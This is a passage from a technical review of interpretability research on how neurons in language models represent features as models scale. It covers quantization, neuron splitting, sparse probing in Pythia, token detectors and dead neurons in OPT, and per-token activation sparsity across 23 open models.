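Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations for the mixed results. The first is the quantization hypothesis. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, such as a fact or a skill, each of which the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models also learn less useful ones.

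They assume that the k-th quantum on the list is useful for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). If missing a quantum always costs the same on the predictions that need it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has an avoidable loss of

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

up to a constant factor. The loss then falls smoothly as a power of n, even though the model learns each quantum all at once. For the first six Pythia sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the number of parameters, though the 6.9B model didn't fit the curve. With that exponent, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss, so the list must have a very long tail.

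The hypothesis would explain why the probing results for parts of speech and compound words barely change with model size. Even the smallest model has learned these features, and it represents them in much the same way as the largest. Facts about people are further down the list, so only larger models have neurons that represent them well.

If this is right, a higher single-neuron score in a larger model needn't mean that superposition has decreased. Suppose the best single neuron for "this person is a politician" scores 0.6 in a small model and 0.9 in a large one. If a 256-neuron probe scores 0.9 in both, the small model already had the information but spread it over many neurons, and the large model has concentrated it. If the 256-neuron probe scores only 0.6 in the small model, the feature is probably new in the large model, and nothing has moved out of superposition. Comparing model sizes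 therefore requires scores at high k as well as at k = 1.

The hypothesis could even imply denser packing. In its simplest version, each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters. Excluding token embeddings, the Pythia models in the comparison grow from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, about 340 times, while the number of neurons grows 43 times. The largest model would then have about eight times as many quanta per neuron as the smallest. If each quantum instead needed a whole neuron, it would take up more parameters in wider models, and the number of quanta per neuron would stay the same. Michaud and colleagues don't say which is closer to the truth. A quantum also doesn't necessarily match one feature, since it is a piece of computation that may involve several features or none of its own.

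The evidence for quanta is stronger in toy models than in language models. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons on 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Wider networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each task went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of widths. In the Pythia models, a few tokens became predictable just as suddenly, but the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret these tokens as depending on several quanta. They also concede that learning may not be discrete, and that larger models might learn different things instead of adding to what small models learn.

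*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this idea to derive a scaling law in which model size and the amount of distinct training text both limit how many quanta a model can learn. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so on this account the largest may have learned fewer rare features than they had room for.

### Neurons that split

The second explanation is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces a neuron for a broad feature with several neurons for narrower ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described the idea in *Softmax Linear Units*, after examining neurons in models with 1 to 64 layers. A small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model had neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a neuron for English-looking tokens in German text split into neurons for specific tokens, such as "die" in German.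 These were informal observations that they hadn't investigated in detail. Their models also used an unusual activation function, designed to make neurons easier to interpret, so splitting may be less clean in ordinary models.

Gurnee and colleagues use the feature "this token is in capital letters" to show how splitting affects a probe. A small model might have one neuron for this feature, while a larger model might have separate neurons for the different reasons people write in capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

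Suppose that each of these reasons accounts for a third of the capitalised tokens, and that each of the three neurons detects its own kind perfectly:

| Neurons used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A small model with one perfect neuron for capitals would score 1.00 at k = 1. The best single neuron's score would then fall by half from the small model to the large one, even though every neuron involved is dedicated and the large model makes finer distinctions. This could be why some plain-text features look sparser in the smallest models, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't trace a split between two Pythia models to confirm it.

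High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron's feature is narrower than the label, as in the table. Low precision with high recall suggests a broader feature or a polysemantic neuron. In the 6.9B model, the best neuron for "verb" was narrower than its label. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. The best neuron for "passive verb" was broader than its label and also fired on neighbouring prepositions.

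Both verb neurons seem to follow a grammatical rule that doesn't match the labels. People chose the labels once and applied them to every model. If small models use broad categories and large models use narrow ones, small models will score better on broad labels and large models on narrow ones. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to use one data set across model sizes.

Most of the labels also describe common features, such as parts of speech and major languages, so the averages can't show whether rarer features became more or less crowded.

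### Composition can look like superposition

If one neuron predicts a feature poorly but several predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of combination.

- "Athlete" might be the union of "footballer", "baseball player" and so on. The neurons would take turns, with only one active for each athlete. In superposition, by contrast, several neurons would be active together. Recording which neurons fire at the same time can therefore tell the two apart.
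- "Living female footballer" might be the conjunction of "living", "female" and "footballer". All three neurons would be active together, just as in superposition, so this test fails. A researcher would have to examine each neuron separately and see whether it responds to one coherent thing, such as every living person, or to unrelated things.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons for gender, for being alive and for particular sports, so the second example is realistic. Interpreting such neurons takes a lot of work, because their apparent meaning can be wrong. Most of the apparent athlete neurons turned out to respond to anything connected with their sport, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

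Some properties have no compact representation. When probes classified statements as true or false, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting something like surprise at an unexpected ending, spread over much of the layer. The true/false label may not correspond to any feature of the model, so this result doesn't show that a "falsehood" feature shares its neurons with many other features.

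Because of these ambiguities, a change in the number of neurons a feature needs does not show whether a layer becomes more or less crowded as models grow. A feature may need fewer neurons in a larger model because the model has combined "living", "female" and "footballer" into a single new feature, which adds to the number of features in the layer. It may need more because a broad neuron has split into narrower ones.

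### Removing one French neuron

Probes show what information a neuron carries, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took a neuron that responds to French, set its activation to zero on every token, and measured the change in the model's loss. Loss on French text rose by an average of 8% in the 70M model, but removing one French neuron from the 6.9B model raised it by only 0.2%. Removing such neurons had almost no effect on the loss for text in other languages.

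The effect is 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has 43 times as many neurons. These ratios are close, but the comparison rests on two models and one neuron in each. Rounding alone could put the true ratio between the effects at about 30 to 57. If each layer's French neurons matter in proportion to their number, extra width can't account for the whole drop, because the number of neurons per layer grows only eightfold.

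The result does show that the larger model depends much less on its best French neuron. There are several possible reasons:

- The model may have many French neurons, either duplicates or specialists for different kinds of French text.
- Later layers may work out the language again from the surrounding words.
- French may be spread over many neurons that also represent other things.

Only the last of these is superposition. One way to tell them apart would be to keep removing French neurons from the 6.9B model until its loss on French also rises by 8%. The neurons would be shared if the loss on text in other languages rose too, and numerous but dedicated to French if it did not.

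The size of the effect is also weak evidence of whether a neuron is dedicated, because a neuron that responds only to French can be redundant and a polysemantic one can be essential. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing neurons for facts about people one at a time had very little effect, even though these neurons predicted the facts well. The model may have retrieved the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may have made up for the loss.

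### Newer models show gains at every k

Gurnee and colleagues studied only the Pythia family, and their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023. They expected their basic findings to hold for those models but couldn't rule out that something important changes at larger sizes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran sparse probes on three newer model families, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They mainly wanted to compare neurons with learned dictionaries, but their results can also be used to compare model sizes. They used 113 classification tasks and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives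 1.

| Model | Layers | MLP width | AUC, k = 1 | AUC, k = 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 0.861 | 0.906 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 0.883 | 0.925 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 0.855 | 0.902 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 0.877 | 0.919 | 0.042 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 28 | 6,144 | 0.837 | 0.886 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 9,728 | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
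| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 12,288 | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.045 |

Single neurons predict better in the larger models of all three families, which agrees with the average trend in Pythia. But probes with 16 neurons improve almost as much, so the gap between the scores at k = 1 and k = 16 shrinks by only 0.003 to 0.005 from the smallest to the largest model in each family. It would shrink much more if larger models mainly concentrated the same information in fewer neurons.

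The two larger Qwen models are the most useful pair to compare because they have the same number of layers, so neither has an advantage when the best layer is chosen. The 8B model is wider, and its scores are 0.012 higher at both k = 1 and k = 16. Most of the improvement in these families therefore seems to come from features being easier to read in general, perhaps because larger models compute them more accurately. Scores this close to 1 leave less room for gains at high k, but that would tend to make features look more concentrated than they are.

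*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is less directly comparable because it probed the entries of learned dictionaries, rather than MLP neurons, in three Pythia models. Accuracy with one entry rose from about 56% at 160M to 59% or 60% at 6.9B. Accuracy with 20 entries also rose, from about 74% to 79%, so here too the gain wasn't limited to k = 1.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found the opposite trend when comparing models from two families. Probes on ten individual dimensions worked far better in Pythia 70M than in the much larger Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because ten dimensions are a larger share of the smaller model's total. The two models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the reason.

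Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the compound-word test on 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they took the best single neuron from the first six layers and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that neuron. The phrase appeared in none of the cases for Gemma 3 4B and in 0.6% of them for Qwen 3 4B, even though probes on these neurons scored well. Neurons in these newer models are evidently no more dedicated to phrases than those in Pythia.

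The rate was much higher in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, at 20.1%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of each layer into groups and uses only a few groups on each token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. With so many neurons, the model may be able to dedicate some to individual phrases, as allocation theory would predict. But the grouping could also make neurons more likely to specialise, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary.

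## Token detectors and dead neurons in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters

Sparse probing starts with a feature and looks for neurons that predict it. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) started with the neurons, recording when each one fired and then looking for the tokens that triggered it. They studied Meta's OPT models, the largest of which is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues probed.

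In the first half of the layers, larger models had more neurons dedicated to single words and more neurons that never fired. Capacity theory predicts the extra dedicated neurons, but it doesn't predict that a layer with more features than neurons will leave thousands of neurons unused.

### What counts as a token detector

OPT models use ReLU, so a neuron with a negative input has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to the residual stream. A neuron with a positive activation adds its output vector, scaled by that activation. Each neuron is therefore either active or inactive on a given input. Pythia models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, so counting their active neurons would require an arbitrary cutoff.

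Voita and colleagues call a neuron dead if its activation was zero on every token in a collection of more than 20 million, drawn from varied sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, code, mathematics problems, court opinions and medical abstracts. For their other analyses, they used a smaller collection of more than 5 million tokens.

A token detector responds to between one and five tokens and has to pass two tests:

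- The neuron fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens is present.
- Those tokens account for at least 95% of all its firing.

This test is much stricter than requiring a good probe score. Suppose a neuron's tokens occur 1,000 times in 5 million. If it fires on 950 of those occurrences, it can fire at most 50 times on the other 4,999,000 tokens and still pass, or about once in 100,000. A neuron that fired on 1% of other text could do well in the compound-word probes, but here it would fire on about 50,000 wrong tokens and fail.

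Under the rules, a neuron can count as a token detector even if its tokens are unrelated, but most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

### More detectors and more dead neurons

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. Smaller models had fewer dead neurons, and their live neurons fired more often. In every model, the second half of the layers had almost no dead neurons. Within a model, the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the live ones fired least often.

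The larger models still have more working neurons per layer because their layers are wider. Each of the 66B model's 64 layers has 36,864 neurons, as many as all 12 layers of the 125M model combined. Even if 70% of them were dead, a layer would have about 11,000 working neurons, while a layer of the 125M model has 3,072 neurons in total.

Larger models also had more token detectors, which are neurons whose firing can be explained by a handful of tokens. The 66B model had 5,351 of them, and together they covered more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. No single layer covered more than about 1,500, and each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not.

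The 5,351 token detectors in the 66B model make up less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in its first half. Even if 70% of those neurons were dead, token detectors would make up only about 1.5% of the living ones. The results show that dedicated neurons exist and become more numerous with model size, but they don't show what most of the other neurons do.

Voita and colleagues found that token detectors help to erase the current token from the residual stream while the model works out the next one. The output vectors of more than 80% of the detectors point away from the tokens they detect. For example, one detector for "weather" makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" less likely. This role may explain why a model dedicates neurons to single tokens even though the residual stream starts out as a vector that identifies the current token. In Pythia,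 Gurnee and colleagues found no sparse representation of particular prefixes and suffixes, and suggested that the token vectors already contain this information.

### Phrases and positions

The results for two- and three-token sequences were similar. Larger models had more specialised neurons, and each layer covered mostly new sequences. The number of three-token sequences with a detector jumped at 30B parameters, which Voita and colleagues take as a sign that larger models represent new families of features.

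That jump is harder to interpret than the counts for single tokens, because the rule for three-token sequences allowed up to 50 triggers per neuron. A token that occurs 40 times in the sample can end at most 40 different three-token sequences. A neuron that responds only to that token, regardless of the two tokens before it, would therefore count as a detector of three-token sequences.

Neurons for position showed a different trend. To find them, Voita and colleagues compared how often a neuron fires at each position p, written f_p, with how often it fires overall, f. The mutual information between firing and position is

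I = (1/T) Σ_p [f_p log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f))]

where T is the length of the text, here 2,048 tokens. A neuron that ignores position scores 0. One that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. They kept neurons above 0.05.

In models smaller than 6.7B, the most common kind of positional neuron switched on and off repeatedly as position increased. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the 125M model had staggered ranges that together covered every position. Larger models had none of these neurons and encoded position less precisely, for example with neurons that never fire beyond a certain position. So a feature can lose its dedicated neurons as models grow, perhaps because exact position is less useful to a model that captures more of the text's meaning. The amount of training may also matter, because when Voita and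 colleagues trained new 125M models, the oscillating neurons were absent after 150,000 batches but present after 300,000.

### Has the early network run out of features?

Voita and colleagues explain the dead neurons and the detectors by the ratio of concepts to neurons. They suggest that early layers mostly encode shallow patterns, such as words and short phrases, which are few enough that many of them can have their own neuron in a wide layer. Later layers encode finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons.

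In terms of capacity theory, early layers would have a fixed number of features, while later layers would have a long tail of them. A wide enough early layer would then have neurons left over. This would explain both trends and the contrast between the two halves of the network.

But the list of shallow patterns is long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and although most never occur, ordinary text surely contains more useful phrases than a layer has neurons. If the jump in three-token sequences at 30B is real, the smaller models still had phrases left to learn, yet they too had dead neurons. In the capacity model, a layer with useful features still to represent would use every neuron.

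In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) instead assume that there are always more features than neurons. They compared pairs of independently trained models from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 30 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that fire on the same tokens in both models. The number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match would fall by more than half. The matching neurons also became more selective as models grew.

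The proposed explanation is that neurons with one main feature recur across models, while neurons that mix many features do so differently in each. Larger models would then gain both kinds of neuron, but the number of mixed neurons would grow faster. This is consistent with the rising number of token detectors in OPT and doesn't require early layers to run out of features. Dead neurons complicate the comparison because they never fire and so can't match, which lowers the share of neurons that match across models. That share is also measured over whole models, so it can't rule out that the early layers alone have more neurons than features.

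### Why neurons die

Some apparently dead neurons may respond to something very rare. OPT trained on about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens would have fired about 1,800 times during training. It would still have about an 82% chance of never firing in a sample of 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that it would support their view, because the model would then be dedicating neurons even to very rare patterns.

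Rarity is unlikely to explain most of the dead neurons. A layer with 70% dead neurons has more than 25,000 of them, and nearly all would have to be reserved for patterns that occur less than about once in ten million tokens. Reserving them this way would imply a surplus of neurons. Capacity theory predicts that rare features share neurons when space is short, and a neuron shared by hundreds of rare features fires much more often than a neuron for one of them.

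A more mundane possibility is that training fails to use the dead neurons. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input, small changes to its incoming weights don't change its output, so their gradient is zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) explains that this leaves training with no signal to revive the neuron. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a survey, lists high learning rates and large negative biases among the factors that make this more likely.

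The 350M OPT model had no dead neurons, and its neurons didn't specialise in a few tokens as those of the other models did. It uses ReLU like the rest, but it normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP block instead of before. A shortage of concepts can't explain why it differs from both smaller and larger models. Where a model normalises apparently affects whether neurons die, and ReLU alone isn't enough to kill them.

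Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tracked neuron activity during training. Their main model had six layers with 32,768 neurons each. In the first layer, 97% of neurons fired at least once in the first batch of 8,192 tokens, but by the end of training only 13% fired in a batch. In the last layer, the share rose from 88% to 96%. Models with wider MLP layers used a smaller share of their neurons, as in OPT.

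Two of their experiments bear on whether the unused neurons were surplus:

- After 5% of training, they permanently switched off every neuron that had not fired in one batch, about 30% of the total. Accuracy over the rest of training didn't change measurably. Switching off the same number at random made performance collapse.
- They trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. If the rest had been surplus, the new model should have used all of its neurons and performed as well. Its performance was substantially worse, and it again left a similar share unused. In the first layer, the original run had used 7,455 neurons, and the new one used 1,364 of the 7,455 available.

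The unused neurons were therefore of no use once they had gone quiet, but starting with fewer neurons made the model worse. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of randomly initialised neurons start out able to learn something useful to their layer. In that case, a layer can have too few useful neurons even while many of its neurons sit idle. They doubt that large updates killed the neurons by accident, because few died while the learning rate was highest.

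The same experiments suggest why early layers may be worst affected. A silent neuron can revive if earlier layers change enough to alter its inputs. In the last layer, 12% of neurons revived, compared with only 0.05% in the first, which has no MLP layers below it. However, these were small models, and silence on one batch is far weaker evidence that a neuron is dead than silence on 20 million tokens.

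Later work on OPT confirms that its activity is concentrated in relatively few neurons, but doesn't repeat the test for dead ones. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that about half of all neurons in OPT-6.7B stay silent through the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text, so at most about half of the model's neurons can be dead. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that the most active 20% of neurons in the lower layers of an OPT model of about that size account for more than 80% of the activity. It found no such concentration in the 1B models it examined, and leaves the reason open.

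Dead neurons also occur without ReLU. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, examined Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and a smooth, gated nonlinearity. Because this nonlinearity doesn't set inactive neurons to exactly zero, they counted a neuron as dead if it activated very weakly and received almost no training signal. About 5,600 of the model's 524,288 neurons were dead by this standard, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary MLP in its first layer, 28.6% of that layer's neurons were dead. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they are unlikely to specialise in one kind of text.

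Dewulf and colleagues trace these dead neurons to Muon, the optimizer used to train both models. Muon rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once, and in the matrices that feed an MLP layer, neurons with small gradients can keep receiving small updates. When they trained their own models with an update that treats neurons more evenly, the dead neurons disappeared and the loss fell, so the neurons were evidently useful. OPT wasn't trained with Muon, so its neurons must have died for another reason, but the result shows that an early layer with dead neurons needn't have run out of features to represent.

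### The conflict with Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first quarter of Pythia's layers use the most superposition, whereas Voita and colleagues found early layers in OPT full of dedicated and idle neurons. The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Pythia | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9B | 66B |
| Neurons per layer in that model | 16,384 | 36,864 |
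| Nonlinearity | GELU | ReLU |
| Features | 21 two-word phrases | All tokens and short sequences |
| Evidence | Neurons that detect a phrase also fire on unrelated ones; weights and biases | Neurons that pass both 95% tests; neurons that never fire |

Much of the conflict disappears because the results concern different features. A layer can dedicate some neurons to common words while its other neurons share a much larger number of phrases. A neuron that fires on "social security" and hundreds of unrelated phrases would fail the 95% tests, so it would not be counted as a detector. Detectors make up at most about 1.5% of living neurons in OPT, which leaves plenty of neurons for such sharing.

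The phrase test would also have missed token detectors in the first MLP, the most obvious place to find them. Gurnee and colleagues left that MLP out of the analysis because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in each layer in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token and can't detect phrases. In OPT, attention comes first, so even the first MLP can use earlier tokens.

Their other evidence comes from weights. They imagine n features, only one of which is active at a time, represented by n evenly spaced directions of length α in two dimensions. To read each feature without errors, a ReLU needs

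α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1, b = −α² cos(2π/n)

where b is its bias. Five features need directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45. Ten need 2.3 and −4.2, and a hundred need 22.5 and −506. Large weights combined with large negative biases would thus be a sign of crowding, and in Pythia they are most pronounced in early layers.

But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction has as many ReLUs as features. Each ReLU is dedicated to one feature, and the superposition is in the vector it reads from. The same is true of a token detector in OPT-66B, which has to pick out one token from about 50,000 in a residual stream with 9,216 dimensions. The weights are therefore good evidence of superposition in the stream, but they don't show whether neurons are shared or dedicated. Large negative biases could even indicate neurons that are close to dying.

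The compound words remain solid evidence that early neurons in Pythia share features. The evidence that early MLP layers share more than later ones is weaker because it comes largely from the weights. Neither study shows whether the sharing declines with size. Rarer firing in the larger OPT models could mean that each neuron has fewer features, or just as many but rarer ones. Telling these apart would require listing everything that a random sample of living neurons responds to, at several model sizes, instead of counting only the neurons that respond to a few tokens.

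## How many neurons each token needs in 23 open models

To estimate how many neurons a model uses on a typical token, researchers can switch off all but the most active neurons on each token and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Counting token detectors doesn't reveal this number.

Larger models need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, part of the increase comes from having more layers, and the number needed within a layer grows more slowly than the model width.

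### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Another group, the shared expert, runs on every token. The selected experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of these, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. Doing this in every layer raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

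This modest damage would raise a loss of 2.00 to 2.06, and the model would typically assign about 6% less probability to the correct next token. On the scaling curve that Michaud and colleagues fitted to Pythia, a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to having about 30% fewer parameters.

The test probably overstates how many neurons a token needs. It ranks neurons by activation, but a weakly active neuron can matter more than a strongly active one if its output vector is longer. Some of what the discarded neurons contribute can also be recovered from the neurons that are kept. When Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned Gemma 3 4B to its strongest neurons, the model's predictions changed a great deal. They then trained a linear map to correct each pruned layer's output, and the predictions moved much closer to the originals.

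### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure comes from a single model. On 28 November 2026, the group inneratom-ai published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on the forum LessWrong, along with a longer paper on its own site. The group measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. The study is very new, and the group asked readers, especially those at Goodfire, to look for mistakes.

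The share fell with size in all four dense families, while the number rose:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase in parameters | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100× | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23× | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7× | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4× | 1.4× |

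In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, which easily outweighed the fall.

The families cover very different ranges of size, which explains much but not all of the variation in the last column. On Gemma 3's trend, a model with four times as many parameters would need about 2.5 times as many neurons per token, compared with 1.4 times on Granite's. The smallest Granite model also needs more neurons per token than the largest OLMo model, which has more than three times as many parameters, so design and training evidently matter as well as size.

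The budget is also slightly stricter for large models because they start from a lower loss, and 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount. This could explain a little of the increase in the number of neurons.

### Separating depth from width

The total per token adds up neurons from every layer, so it would rise with depth even if each layer worked exactly as before. For Gemma 3, the published dimensions are enough to separate the two effects:

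| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 62 | 3.4× |
| Model width | 640 | 5,376 | 8.4× |
| MLP width | 2,048 | 21,504 | 10.5× |
| Share of neurons needed | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57× |
| Neurons needed per layer | 776 | 4,623 | 6.0× |
| Neurons needed per layer, divided by model width | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.71× |

The 20.5-fold increase comes from 3.4 times as many layers, with 6.0 times as many neurons needed per layer. The model width grew 8.4-fold, so each layer of the larger model needs fewer neurons per dimension of the residual stream.

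If the needed neurons all write to the stream with equal strength, in directions that overlap no more than random ones do, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1 divided by the model width. One neuron's squared overlaps with the other needed neurons in its layer then add up to roughly the ratio in the last row. That ratio falls from 1.21 to 0.86, so under these assumptions interference within a layer decreases slightly.

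But the stream also carries the output of earlier layers. Across all layers, the needed neurons add about 22 outputs per dimension in the small model and 53 in the large one. If none of these outputs were erased, the stream would become more crowded with scale, despite its greater width. Some are erased, as the token detectors in OPT show, but nobody has measured what share.

### Activation sparsity in other models

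Researchers noticed the falling share several years earlier, while looking for ways to make models cheaper to run. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted nonzero activations in T5, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. About half of all activations were nonzero before training, but only about 3% were nonzero afterwards in the standard-sized model.

They then varied depth and MLP width separately, which developers of model families rarely do. Deeper models had a lower share of active neurons, and the share was below 1% in many middle layers of a 32-layer model. Wider MLP layers also had a lower share of active neurons, but more active neurons in total. So the pattern in Gemma 3 appears even when only the MLP width changes.

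Most current models don't produce exact zeros, so the newer studies measure how many activations a model can lose. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept the largest activations on each token until their absolute values added up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total. They lowered that fraction until average accuracy on nine tasks, including reading comprehension and trivia, fell by 1%. Multiplying the shares they report by the MLP width gives the average number of neurons needed per layer:

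| Model | Model width | Share needed, pretrained | Neurons per layer, pretrained | Neurons per layer, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 49.8% | 3,441 | 3,457 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 41.4% | 4,243 | 3,807 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 30.5% | 4,691 | 3,261 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 25.9% | 5,565 | 3,430 |

In the pretrained models, the number of neurons each token needs per layer rises by 62% as model width grows almost fivefold. In the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, that number hardly changes. The total per token still rises in those versions, from about 90,000 to 213,000, but entirely because the wider models have more layers.

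This growth is much slower than the loss test implies, though that comparison starts from a smaller model. The choice of test may also matter, because loss changes with every small shift in the predicted probabilities, whereas accuracy falls only when an answer changes from right to wrong. A large model that gets a question right by a wide margin can tolerate more damage before its answer becomes wrong.

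The other families in the study are less regular. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have the same MLP width, but the 3B model has a wider residual stream and 28 layers instead of 16. Each token needs about 4,130 neurons per layer in the 3B model and 4,550 in the 1B model. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have the same model width, but the 32B model has twice as many neurons per layer. Each token needs about 9,500 neurons per layer in the 32B model and 3,900 in the 14B model, so the share needed is higher in the larger model.

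The shape of a model may explain some of this. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports experiments on ReLU models with 100 million parameters and nine ratios of width to number of layers. The share of active neurons rose with the ratio until the ratio reached about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5 7B is wider and shallower than the 3B model and needs a larger share of its neurons. But across Gemma 3, the share falls as the ratio rises from 36 to 87, so shape can't be the main influence there.

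### Shared experts and sorted tokens

Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, so it isn't directly comparable with the 21.5% for the largest Gemma model. inneratom-ai calculates that, with those neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. That implies a shared expert of about 500 neurons, so the rule keeps about 830 of 4,600 active neurons in each layer. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model can stay within the 2.9% budget with only 12% of them, or about 550.

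Even 12% is a smaller share than in any Gemma 3 model. But shares in dense and mixture-of-experts models aren't fully comparable, because the router excludes most of a mixture-of-experts layer's neurons before the count begins. Some of the remaining neurons are still dispensable. Szatkowski and colleagues found that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts on each token, can lose about as large a share of their activations as dense layers can.

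Routing also affects how specialised neurons appear to be. In a dense model, a researcher would call a neuron polysemantic if it responded to both French verbs and closing brackets in code. If the same neuron belonged to an expert that receives only French text, it would never run on code and would seem dedicated to French verbs.

That appearance is partly accurate, since the model never uses the neuron for anything else. But it makes comparisons with dense models unfair, because many dense neurons would also seem dedicated if researchers tested them only on French. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, it then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters, so sorting the tokens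 accounts for much of their apparent selectivity.

The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not hold there. It is still a reason for caution about *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which reports from probing experiments that expert neurons are much less polysemantic than dense ones, and describes the router as a filter that restricts an expert to related tokens. A dense model tested on equally narrow groups of tokens would be a better baseline.

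### A neuron count is not a feature count

The toy models predicted that the number of features a layer can hold depends heavily on how many are active at once. The number of neurons needed per token would be an estimate of that quantity if each active feature used exactly one neuron, but there is no guarantee that it does. Two invented layers of 100 neurons illustrate the problem:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
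|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed per token | 10 | 10 |
| Neurons per feature | 1 | 5 |
| Features active per token | 10 | 2 |
| Features in total | 100 | 1,000 |
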